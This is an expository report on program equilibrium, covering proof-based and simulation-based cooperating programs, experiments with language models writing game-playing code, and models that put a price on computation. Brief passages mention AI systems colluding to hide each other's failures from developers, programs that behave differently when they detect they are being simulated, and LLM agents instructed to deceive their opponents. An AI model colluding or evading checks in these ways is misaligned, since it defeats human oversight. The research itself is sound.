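Every simulated population became fully cooperative at or above these transparency levels. Below them, populations settled on mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling between programs. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level, even though the simulated populations moved away from it when transparency was high enough.

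These thresholds may not hold outside the simulation. The players could choose only from eight known programs and couldn't write a new defector designed to look like FairBot. If they could do this freely, the result about unnoticed changes suggests that cooperation would collapse. The thresholds also assume that the unresolved proofs about failed searches don't fit within the limit. If they do, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no longer a single transparency level above which it always occurs.

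Duclaux and colleagues are interested in transparency partly because developers may have AI systems check each other's work. Systems that cooperate in that setting could cover up each other's failures, so a developer might want to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

### Why proving the other player's move does no harm

When FairBot cooperates with another FairBot, it has already proved that the other will cooperate. Dai's faster player also knows its opponent's move, but it defects because that is the best reply. FairBot's code makes it cooperate once it finds the proof, without looking for the best reply, and the other FairBot's proof depends on this.

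Critch argues that nobody can defect against a FairBot and have it cooperate, even if the two programs run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time. Neither printout can affect the other, so from a causal point of view each FairBot seems to have a reason to print "defect". But if one program's code told it to defect after finding the proof, the other program would have found no proof of cooperation.

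A defender of CDT can accept this as a reason to submit FairBot, since the submitted code affects what the other program can prove, and there is no further choice to make after submission.

Once both limits are above the threshold, two FairBots cooperate and get 3 each, however much more computing power they have. The extra power doesn't make them less trustworthy, because the proof depends on how each program responds to finding a proof, not on how much else it could work out. A player with a fast computer can therefore stay trustworthy, but it has to show that learning the other player's move won't make it defect.

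This works well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because both players can aim for the same outcome, whereas in a game like dividing ten dollars, they want different splits. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot and PrudentBot turn such games into bargaining problems but don't show how to solve them.

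## Programs that cooperate by simulation

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove what its opponent will do. Nobody can prove much about some programs, such as large neural networks, but it is usually possible to run them. A player could therefore submit a program that runs its opponent and copies the result:

```
# NaiveBot
run other_program against NaiveBot
make the same move
```

NaiveBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. It also works well if its owner submits it first and lets the other player read it, because the other player then does best by submitting a program that cooperates. But two NaiveBots never make a move. The first runs the second, the second runs a copy of the first, and so on, and no run can finish until the next one does.

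### Cooperating at once with a small probability

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by giving every run a small probability, ε, of cooperating without looking at the opponent. Here is the program with ε set to 5%:

```
# ε-grounded FairBot
with probability 0.05:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run other_program against this program
    make the same move
```

If both players submit it, the first program usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, but each run has a 5% chance of cooperating at once. Eventually one does. The run that called it copies its move, and each earlier run does the same, back to the first. The two programs therefore always cooperate with each other.

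The chain has no maximum length, but it contains 1/ε runs on average, counting the real one. When ε is 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and fewer than one chain in a hundred is longer than 90 runs.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against the same opponent. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The ε-grounded program does something similar in a one-round game by copying the opponent's simulated move. He shows that one can convert other strategies for repeated games in the same way, as long as they respond only to the opponent's last move.

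### How small ε has to be

An opponent that always defects gets 5 when the ε-grounded program cooperates at once and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 4ε. If ε is at most 1/2, this is no more than the 3 it could get by cooperating. But an opponent can also randomise, which makes the limit on ε stricter.

Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *p* each time it runs. The ε-grounded program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. The simulated opponent and the real one make separate random choices, so the two players' moves are independent. The opponent's average payoff is

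1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*p* − (1 − ε)*p*²

This payoff equals 3 when *p* is 1, and its slope there is 1 − 3ε. If ε is at most 1/3, the payoff rises all the way to *p* = 1, and the opponent does best by always cooperating. If ε is higher, the opponent gains by defecting occasionally. With ε at 0.4, always defecting earns 2.6 and always cooperating earns 3, but cooperating five times in six earns 3.02.

We can also derive the 1/3 without the formula. An opponent that nearly always cooperates gains 2 each time it defects instead. Each percentage point of extra defection lowers the ε-grounded program's cooperation by 1 − ε percentage points, and the opponent loses 3 each time that program defects instead of cooperating. The opponent therefore gains nothing overall by defecting if 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, which means ε is at most 1/3.

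Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives the limit on ε as 2/3 because he uses a game in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. Defecting then gains exactly 1 whatever the other player does, so the condition is that 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, and randomising makes no difference. He also points out that one player can set ε to zero, because the other player's ε is enough to end the chain.

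A smaller ε gives less away to defectors but makes the chain longer:

| ε | Average number of runs against a copy | DefectBot gets | ε-grounded program gets against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.67 |

Like NicerBot, the ε-grounded program cooperates slightly more often than an opponent that sometimes defects. FairBot is safer in this respect because it never gives a defector anything. The ε-grounded program's extra cooperation equals ε times the opponent's chance of defecting, so it shrinks as the opponent cooperates more. With ε at 0.05, the program cooperates 99.05% of the time with an opponent that cooperates 99% of the time. That opponent gets 2.99, so it gains nothing by defecting occasionally, whereas it would gain if the program always added a full percentage point.

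### Why knowing the opponent's move does no harm

In Dai's Prisoner's Dilemma, the slower player won't cooperate because the faster one simulates it and then defects. The ε-grounded program also simulates its opponent, but its code commits it to copying the move it simulates.

If someone submits a program that always defects, as Dai's faster player does, the ε-grounded program detects this by running it, and the new program gets 1.2 instead of 3. Copying was also the best policy for Dai's second player, but that player couldn't show the first that it would copy. Here each player can find out what the other will do by running its program.

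Both players therefore need enough computing power to run each other's programs. If one program does 10¹⁰⁰ steps of calculation before it moves, a weaker computer can't run it to find out what move it makes. Critch's proof-based programs have an important advantage over simulation because they can cooperate with programs too big to run.

The opponent also must not be able to tell a simulation from the real game. In the formal game it can't, because it receives the same input in both. On a real computer, a program might detect the difference from the clock or the available memory. It could then cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game, for a payoff of 5.

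### The cost of going back and forth

In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Daniel Filan (2026) objected that the long chain of simulations seems wasteful. Two FairBots need only enough time for one proof, whereas two ε-grounded programs take longer as ε gets smaller, and nearly every run only starts another simulation.

Oesterheld largely agreed, but suggested a shortcut. A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, often simplifies the code before it runs. It could detect that both programs have this form and pick the length of the chain at random from the right distribution, without making the runs. It could also detect that every chain ends in cooperation and that every earlier run copies it, so the answer is "cooperate" whatever the length.

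Filan pointed out that such a compiler is really checking for certain proofs. That seems right, so the shortcut has some limits of proof-based cooperation. It saves time with simple, familiar programs, but an opaque opponent still has to run in full.

### Meeting programs that use proofs

Players who write their programs separately might choose different methods. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld proves that the ε-grounded program and FairBot cooperate with each other.

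Let P be "the ε-grounded program cooperates with FairBot". If P is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. The ε-grounded program then cooperates too, either at once or by copying FairBot. So if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so both programs cooperate.

CIMCIC, a program from Critch and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The proof is even easier when the opponent is the ε-grounded program, because that statement follows directly from the opponent's code, without Löb's theorem.

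PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove defect against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxes this condition to require a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.95 when ε is 0.05. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and the ε-grounded program defects with probability 1 − ε.

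Any two of these four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium, given suitable values of ε and θ. CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of them. The note mostly ignores limits on proof length. These limits matter little for FairBot, but they cause the open problem about PrudentBot described in the previous section.

### Whether to cooperate with CooperateBot

Like FairBot, the ε-grounded program cooperates with CooperateBot, although defecting would earn 5. Filan found this disappointing. Oesterheld answered that a clever opponent might have chosen CooperateBot at random from a list of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that defects against the first would then lose the cooperation of the second.

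Filan replied that most things people encounter aren't strategic at all, and that people do enter naive programs in real tournaments. Oesterheld agreed. He guessed that perhaps 30% of tournament entries do nothing useful, and thought that a player who wants to win should exploit as many of these as possible. An extra line of code could make the ε-grounded program defect against any program that never reads its opponent's code, but he considered this a trick rather than a solution.

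Ideally, the program would check whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. This is hard to do by simulation because the opponent responds to the program's code, not its move. Simulating the opponent against DefectBot only shows how the opponent treats a different program.

### More players and longer memories

The ε-grounded program may not halt if it runs more than one simulation. If there are three players and each program simulates both of the others, each run starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average, or 1.9 when ε is 0.05. New runs then start faster than old ones end, and the process has only about a 5% chance of finishing.

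In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can avoid this by picking one of the others at random and copying its move. But sometimes a player needs to know who defected first. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives an example in which players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8. Player 1 can only take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may only have been responding to a defection by player 3, so player 1 doesn't know which of them to punish.

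In the 2025 paper, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer overcome this by controlling when the simulations stop. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it makes its opening move. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front.

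For example, let ε be 0.05 and the list begin 0.62, 0.31, 0.02, so the count is two. The program runs every program on the list starting at 0.02, where the count is zero, and on the list starting at 0.31, where the count is one. These runs give it the history of two earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game, and it chooses its move in the third. All the simulations stop at the same number, so they can't multiply forever.

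The program can now follow strategies that depend on the whole history, such as cooperating until someone defects and then punishing them forever. Carrying out every run separately would still take infinitely long on average, since the number of runs at least triples with each extra round when there are three players. But most of the runs are duplicates, so if the program stores and reuses each result, the average running time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε.

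### What shared randomness adds

Cooper and colleagues first suppose that all the programs receive the same random list. They prove that, for any average payoffs the players could get by coordinating their moves, some equilibrium achieves those payoffs, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit them to by punishing them. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem. Tennenholtz proved one in 2004 for programs that, like CliqueBot, compare each other's text. The new programs achieve a similar range of outcomes without depending on exact wording.

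That range includes lopsided outcomes. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time. The first then gets 1.8 on average and the second gets 3.8, but 1.8 is still better for the first than the 1 they would get from mutual defection. So simulation, like proof, doesn't solve the bargaining problem.

The players can achieve less if each program has its own private list. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects against two cooperators gets 14, and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, each pirate gets 9, whatever the third does.

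With a shared list, the pirates can all cooperate. Suppose that whenever a pirate defects in the imaginary repeated game, the other two hire lawyers in every later round. The defector gains 4 if the current round is the real one and loses 1 if the real one comes later. If the game has reached the current round, that round is the real one with probability ε, so the threat deters defection if 4ε ≤ 1 − ε, or ε ≤ 1/5.

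With private lists, each pirate feeds their own random numbers to the simulations, so the pirates learn how often the others defect but not whether they are defecting this time. Pirate 1 can arrange to defect with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one pirate's simulations. Each of the other two then sees her defect in simulation with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of whether she really defects. Both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and she averages 10.75. If they punish her by defecting instead, she averages about 10.66. Either way she gets more than the 10 she would get from full cooperation, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

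No other program that relies only on simulation can fix this, because any such program can detect defections only in rounds earlier than its own. Let *t* be the latest round that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose she defects from round *t* onwards. To deter her, pirate 2 must catch her at least 3/4 of the time, so he must reach round *t* + 1 that often. He could then defect from round *t* + 1 onwards, and to deter him, pirate 1 must reach round *t* + 2 at least 3/4 of the time. But *t* is the latest round she reaches that often, so the pirates cannot both be deterred.

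Private randomness is enough in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's moves. The game with players 2 and 3 is one of these. A player who defects in this game gains 5 but loses 3 when the other defects in response and another 3 when player 1 punishes them. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

Sometimes it also helps to simulate an opponent more than once. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending the money doubles it to $6, and player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. If player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if the program returns $4, player 2 does best by keeping all $6 with probability 1/4. This earns player 2 $2.25 on average, compared with $2 from always returning $4. If player 1 runs the program twice and sends the money only if it returns $4 both times, player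 2 does best by always returning $4. Both simulations end quickly because player 2's program doesn't need to simulate anyone.

Extra simulations aren't always possible, because they can again cause runs that never stop. No one yet knows exactly which outcomes simulation can achieve without shared randomness.

### Language models that write the programs

People wrote all the programs discussed so far. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write them.

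The first experiment tested whether models could understand such programs. Each model read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from an existing software library, and predicted whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time on the original code, 88% with class names hidden, and 84% with nearly every meaningful name replaced. Models made more mistakes on strategies that use randomness.

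Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a model with this skill could decide whether to reciprocate another program's cooperation. But the test doesn't measure whether the other program punishes defection, which the model would most need to know. Tit for tat does and CooperateBot doesn't, but they get the same label because both cooperate in all ten rounds.

In the main experiment, pairs of agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play for them. Each program could read its opponent's code and then played ten rounds. The agents then saw each other's code and the results, and wrote new programs. They did this ten times in each run, and each pairing had ten runs. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting their opponent, and some that they could use deception wherever it helped.

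The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, with our payoffs, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes one.

All three kinds of agent generally scored highest when paired with a cooperative agent. The other two kinds moderately exploited cooperative agents, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the programs, and it labeled some of the deceptive agents' code as designed to mislead.

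The programs read their opponents' code most in the first of the ten attempts, and much less after that. The agents were still adapting to each other, since GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of later programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous one. They did this by rewriting their own code between attempts, instead of having their programs analyse the opponent's code during play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and often resembled tit for tat.

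The experiment is weak evidence about program equilibrium because its programs play ten rounds, so they can reward and punish an opponent without reading any code. The programs described by Oesterheld and by Barasz and colleagues cooperate in a single round. The results also come from one model and two games.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful kinds of agent become more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over whatever the starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

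### Agents that learn by adjusting numbers

Modern AI systems mostly learn by making small changes to a large set of numbers, called parameters, rather than by choosing between whole programs. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a simple version of this. Each player *i* chooses one number, θᵢ, between −B and B. Player 1 cooperates with probability

σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

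and player 2 does the same with the two numbers swapped. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 1/2. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. If γ is zero, each player ignores the other's number.

Each player starts near zero and repeatedly adjusts its number in the direction that raises its own payoff. Todorov and colleagues prove that the players start to move towards cooperation if γ is above a threshold, which is 3/7 with our payoffs.

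To see why, suppose both players cooperate half the time. Player 1 gets 2 more by defecting than by cooperating if player 2 cooperates, and 1 more if player 2 defects, so raising player 1's probability of cooperating lowers its payoff by an average of 1.5 per unit of probability. Player 2's cooperation raises player 1's payoff by 3 if player 1 cooperates and by 4 if player 1 defects, an average of 3.5 per unit. Raising θ₁ increases player 2's probability of cooperating by γ times as much as player 1's, so it raises player 1's payoff when 3.5γ is greater than 1.5.

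This matches the earlier threshold for an EDT agent facing a near-copy. That agent cooperates if the other player makes the same move more than 5/7 of the time, which means that the other player's probability of cooperating is more than 3/7 higher when the agent cooperates than when it defects. In both cases, the decision depends on how much the other player's cooperation changes with one's own. But the dependence here is causal, because each player's number directly enters the other's rule, so a CDT agent would also take it into account.

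Moving towards cooperation at first doesn't guarantee a stable result. When γ is 0.5, which is above the threshold, and the numbers can range from −5 to 5, two players who both choose 5 nearly always cooperate and get about 3 each. But if one switches to −5, that player cooperates only 8% of the time, while the other still cooperates 92% of the time. Switching raises the player's payoff to about 4.55, so mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium. When γ is 1.5, a player who switches to −5 lowers the other's cooperation to 8% and barely changes their own, so neither player gains by switching. Todorov and colleagues therefore test for equilibrium separately, by fixing one player's number at the cooperative extreme and checking whether the other's best choice is the same extreme.

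The players in this model can see each other's numbers in full and can't choose to ignore them. Like the ε-grounded program, they are committed to a rule for responding to each other. Todorov and colleagues relax this commitment in a version where a small neural network helps determine each player's behaviour, and the rule is learned along with the players' numbers. A player's sensitivity to the other's number, divided by their sensitivity to their own, then takes the place of γ. Training reached high payoffs for both players when this ratio started at 1.5. It didn't reliably find a cooperative rule when both sensitivities started at zero, although the network could represent one.

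## Games in which computation has a price

In the games so far, computation was free, and computing more hurt an agent only when someone else predicted how it would use the result. Real computation takes time and money, which gives an agent a simpler reason to do less of it. Economists and computer scientists have built several models in which each player chooses how much to compute and has a charge for that computation deducted from its payoff.

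### Payoffs that shrink with every step

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) adds discounting to the program game. A program can run for any number of steps, but if it takes *t* steps, its player receives only δᵗ times the usual payoff, where δ is slightly below 1. A player whose program never stops gets nothing, so two NaiveBots would both get 0.

The number of steps worth taking depends on the ratio between the payoffs. Suppose δ is 0.999, and a player can get 1 by defecting at once or 3 by first checking the other program. A check that takes t steps is worth running if 3 × 0.999ᵗ is greater than 1, which holds up to about 1,100 steps. If the check raised the payoff only from 2.9 to 3, it would be worth at most about 34 steps. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹² for the computers of 2008, which would allow the first check about 1.1 trillion steps.

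He proves a folk theorem for this model. Each player has a minimum payoff, which is the most it could secure against an opponent that saw its move and chose the most harmful reply. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimum is 1. The theorem covers every way of coordinating the players' moves, random or not, that gives both players at least their minimum. If δ is close enough to 1, some equilibrium gives them almost exactly the same average payoffs. The theorem requires that no payoff is negative and that each player gets more than its minimum in at least one outcome of the game.

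The programs in the proof resemble CliqueBot, except that each contains a random string of bits, which the comparison ignores. If the rest of the text matches, each program combines the two strings to choose its move. In Chicken, for instance, one bit each is enough. The first driver swerves if the bits are equal, and the second swerves if they differ. A player who picks a bit deliberately gains nothing, because the other player's bit is random. If the rest doesn't match, the program simulates its opponent and makes whichever move hurts it most. The pirates of the previous section couldn't coordinate with private random numbers, but here each program can read the other's.

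The price does rule out some agreements. Fortnow gives this game as an example:

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays up** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1 plays down** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The players might agree to randomize between up-left and down-right, for average payoffs of 1 and 3. But player 1 can get 1 by playing up immediately and can never get more than 1, so spending even one step checking player 2's program leaves player 1 worse off. If player 1 doesn't check, player 2 does best by always playing left, so no equilibrium comes close to the agreed payoffs.

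Discounting also changes what counts as good play in hard games. Fortnow considers chess with payoffs of 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. If the discount factor δ is 1 − 10⁻¹², a certain win that takes more than about 4.6 trillion steps to find is worth less than resigning at once. So if there is no quick way to play perfectly, perfect play is not an equilibrium. He expects equilibrium play to look more like the way people and chess programs play, searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning, but he doesn't prove this.

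### Choosing a machine

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, use a more general measure of computation. Each player chooses a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer program. The player's payoff depends on the machines' outputs and the complexity of their computations. Complexity can mean running time, memory, program size or even the difficulty of finding the program. In the basic version, the machines don't read each other's code.

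Their simplest example has one player, who sees a large odd number and is asked whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. An unlimited reasoner would always work out the answer. A player who pays for computation should decline unless becoming about 99.9% sure costs less than $1.

It matters whether the player chooses the machine before or after seeing the number. For any number, either a machine that always outputs "prime" or one that always outputs "not prime" gives the right answer in a single step. A player who could find out which of them was right without reducing their payoff would never need to test anything. Choosing the machine before seeing the number is like choosing a policy, since the machine has to work for every number the player might see.

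*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2010), a companion paper on single agents, examines the value of information that makes a calculation easier. In its example, a safe contains a secret worth $1,000,000. The combination has 40 binary digits, and the agent has time to try 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. The chance of success is about one in a million, so the attempt is worth about 95 cents. If the agent learns the first 20 digits, it can try every remaining combination and is certain to open the safe.

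The usual measure of the value of information seems to give these digits no value, because they say nothing about the secret itself. Halpern and Pass therefore define the value of computational information. Let *M* be a machine, u_M its payoff after computing costs, and *q* what the agent learns. The value is

E[max_M E(u_M | *q*)] − max_M E(u_M)

The first term is the average payoff if the agent learns *q* and then picks the best machine, and the second is the payoff from the best machine without *q*. For the first 20 digits, the difference is nearly the whole $1,000,000. For such calculations to make sense, the model has to represent logical uncertainty, which it does by including states that mathematics rules out, such as one in which a composite number is prime.

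The value of computational information is never negative, because an agent that learns *q* can still use the machine it would have picked without it. Halpern and Pass measure the value of a faster computer similarly, by comparing the best payoffs with and without it. That value can't be negative either, as long as the agent never prefers a computation that uses more resources. For an agent acting alone, then, Yudkowsky was right that it can always use less computing power.

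Such an agent may still choose to ignore evidence. Suppose it has to guess a hidden bit, earns 1 for a correct guess, and can read any number of independent signals that are each right 70% of the time. Following the majority gives it a 78.4% chance of being right with three signals and 83.7% with five. If reading each signal reduces its payoff by 0.03 and it has to decide in advance how many to read, it does best by reading three.

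Even when computing time is free, if it is limited, using it on one problem leaves less for others. In *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, Larson and Sandholm (2000) study two delivery companies that could save money by pooling their vans. Before a deadline, each company can use its computing time on its own routes, the other company's routes or a joint plan. One company then makes a single offer, and if the other refuses, both use their own routes.

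Time a company spends on the joint plan increases what the companies have to share, but leaves that company with worse routes of its own to fall back on. If the companies know in advance who will make the offer and how quickly each plan improves, the company receiving the offer should work only on its own routes, because it can expect an offer just good enough to match them, and any agreement will use the other company's joint plan.

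### When randomising costs extra

A price on computation can create an equilibrium in a game that otherwise has none. In Fortnow's example, two players each name a whole number. The player with the larger number wins $100, and they split it if the numbers are equal. The ordinary game has no equilibrium, because a player can always gain by naming a larger number. In his model, the players submit programs, and it is an equilibrium for both to submit one that names 1 against a copy of itself, and otherwise simulates its opponent and names a number one higher. Each then gets nearly $50, and a player who switches to any other program gets nothing.

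Putting a price on computation can also leave a game with no equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Halpern and Pass suppose that a program that always makes the same move costs 1 and a program that randomises costs 2. Against any strategy, some single move does at least as well as randomising and costs less, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one of them can gain by switching to the move that beats the other's, so the game has no equilibrium.

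The same problem arises if randomising costs little but takes time. A program that can toss only a fixed number of coins can't choose each move with a probability of exactly one third, because every probability it produces is a whole number divided by a power of two. It can get extremely close by tossing two coins and playing rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads, tossing again after two tails. If the first 10,000 tosses are free, the chance that it uses them all without choosing a move is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Opponents have almost nothing to gain from such a small imbalance, so the lack of an exact equilibrium hardly matters here. Halpern and Pass also prove that a finite, computable game has an equilibrium whenever randomising over a finite set of machines costs nothing extra.

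Imperfect randomness may be good enough if predicting it takes too much effort. Professional tennis players switch between serving left and right too often to be truly random. Suppose a receiver could use this pattern to guess correctly 50.5% of the time, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. Over 100 serves, he would gain one point on average. If that isn't worth the effort of predicting, he shouldn't try, and the server has no need to randomise better. Likewise, the slower player in rock-paper-scissors could choose moves using a calculation that the faster player could complete but wouldn't find worth the effort.

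### A price on memory

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, cooperation normally unravels from the last round backwards, as one-boxing did in the series of ASP problems. In experiments, people often cooperate anyway.

Halpern and Pass explain this by assuming that using memory lowers a player's payoff. In their version, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and −3 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets −5. The game lasts *N* rounds, and payoffs in round *m* are multiplied by δᵐ, so here δ discounts later rounds instead of computing steps.

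Tit for tat requires no memory in this model, because each machine receives the other's last move. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2δᴺ. But a machine must count the rounds to do this, and it doesn't benefit from counting if using memory reduces its payoff by at least 2δᴺ. Defecting earlier doesn't help, since it gains 2 in one round and loses at least 6 in the next. Two players using tit for tat are therefore in equilibrium if δ is above 0.5 and the game has more than two rounds.

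With δ at 0.99, using memory has to reduce a player's payoff by at least 0.73 in a game of 100 rounds, but only by 0.013 in a game of 500. Without discounting, defecting in the last round gains 2 however long the game is, and Halpern and Pass assume instead that the reduction for using memory grows without limit as games get longer.

If using memory lowers only one player's payoff, that player can still use tit for tat, while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. Before discounting, this defection raises the second player's payoff by 2 and lowers the first player's by 8. But in a long game both do much better than they would by always defecting, so the first player's limits help both. Halpern and Pass suggest testing their explanation by showing people a counter of the rounds remaining. If people then played differently, this would suggest that keeping count had been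 a burden.

### Machines with few states

These models grew out of work in the 1980s on finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. Tit for tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A machine that cooperates for 99 rounds and then defects needs about 100, because it has to count the rounds.

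*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman 1985) showed that limiting the complexity of strategies, even to a very high level, can make cooperation an equilibrium. If the machines playing the game have too few states to count the rounds, neither can wait until the last round to defect. Neyman's later *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that cooperation can still be an equilibrium when both machines have enough states to count the rounds, as long as the limit on one machine's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game.

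In these equilibria, the machines begin with random moves that they have to store, which uses up states they would need for counting. Halpern and Pass don't find such equilibria a convincing explanation of why people cooperate, because the strategies are so complicated.

A larger machine doesn't always have an advantage. Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* describes a result by Ben-Porath about games like matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. To beat a machine with *n* states in the long run, a player needs a machine whose size grows exponentially with *n*. When *n* is large, slightly more than 2ⁿ states are enough, but a machine only a thousand times larger than its opponent gains almost nothing, because the opponent can repeat a random sequence too long for it to learn.

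Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the limit with a preference for fewer states that matters only when average payoffs are equal. The game goes on forever. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1.

Rubinstein proves that the fee makes steady cooperation impossible in an endless game, where it would otherwise be easy to sustain. Suppose both players use tit for tat. They always cooperate, so neither machine ever enters its defecting state, and each player can save the fee by removing that state. This leaves a machine that always cooperates, which the other player can exploit. The players could use the state by defecting in the first round, but each would then want to remove it after that round. In any solution, either each player gets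 0 or their combined payoff averages 2, compared with 4 from steady cooperation.

Penalizing complexity helps cooperation in one model and destroys it in the other because the models penalize different abilities. Halpern and Pass penalize counting rounds, which a player needs to do only to exploit the other, while Rubinstein penalizes the ability to punish, which protects a player from being exploited. He compares the loss of this ability to the decline of institutions and human abilities that people don't use regularly.

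### Paying to check for defectors

Checking what an opponent will do is also a form of protection that takes computation even when everyone cooperates. Logically correlated agents may not need to check. The following example is original to this report.

Players meet at random and play our Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A share *m* of them always defect, and the rest are copies of one another. A copy can cooperate without checking, or it can give up *c* of its payoff to find out what its opponent will do, then cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

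If each copy's choice goes with the others' choice, it should compare what happens when all the copies follow the same rule:

| Rule the copies follow | Average payoff | If *m* is 5% and *c* is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate unchecked | 3(1 − *m*) | 2.85 |
| Check first | 3(1 − *m*) + *m* − *c* | 2.80 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1.00 |

Checking adds 1 to a copy's payoff against each defector, or *m* on average, but always subtracts *c*. The copies therefore do better by skipping the check when *m* is below *c*, because they lose less to defectors than they would by checking everyone.

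An agent that holds the other copies' choices fixed will instead defect if it expects them to cooperate without checking, because defecting then earns 5(1 − *m*) + *m*, or 4.80 in the example. If all the copies reason this way and expect each other to defect, each gets 1.

The copies may do better if each randomises separately. In one equilibrium with the same numbers, each copy checks 50% of the time, cooperates unchecked about 45% of the time and defects about 5% of the time. Defections then make up 10% of all moves, just enough to make checking worthwhile, and every option earns 2.70. Agents that take their correlation into account get 2.85, because they don't need to deter each other from defecting.

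They do need to be correlated with enough of the population. Suppose a share *s* of the players choose as the agent does, a share *m* always defect, and everyone else always cooperates. Cooperating without checking still earns 3(1 − *m*), but defecting now earns 5 − 4*s* − 4*m*. Cooperating is better only if *s* exceeds (2 − *m*)/4, which is just under 49% when *m* is 5%.

### When free computation still does harm

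A copy that checks its opponent in this example still cooperates if it finds a cooperator. Dai's faster player would treat the computed move as fixed and defect. If the copies did the same, those that checked would defect against everyone and get only 1 − *c*. Skipping the check would then be better even if *c* were zero, as long as fewer than two thirds of the players always defected.

Models that put a price on computation don't capture this kind of harm. Their agents compute less to save time, memory or money, and would have no reason to do so if computation were free, whereas Dai's faster player loses even though its computation is free.

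The models also don't explain how an agent could decide to compute less. A player picks a program before the game starts, and Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their model doesn't reduce the player's payoff for working out which program is best. Dai's faster player has to decide whether to compute less using the same reasoning that the slower player is trying to predict.

Halpern and Pass were exploring a model in which an agent starts with a few machines it understands. One of them "thinks", which may lead the agent to better machines, and the agent can stop thinking and act at any time. The model resembles Dai's UDT2, in which one candidate program computes for another interval before choosing again.

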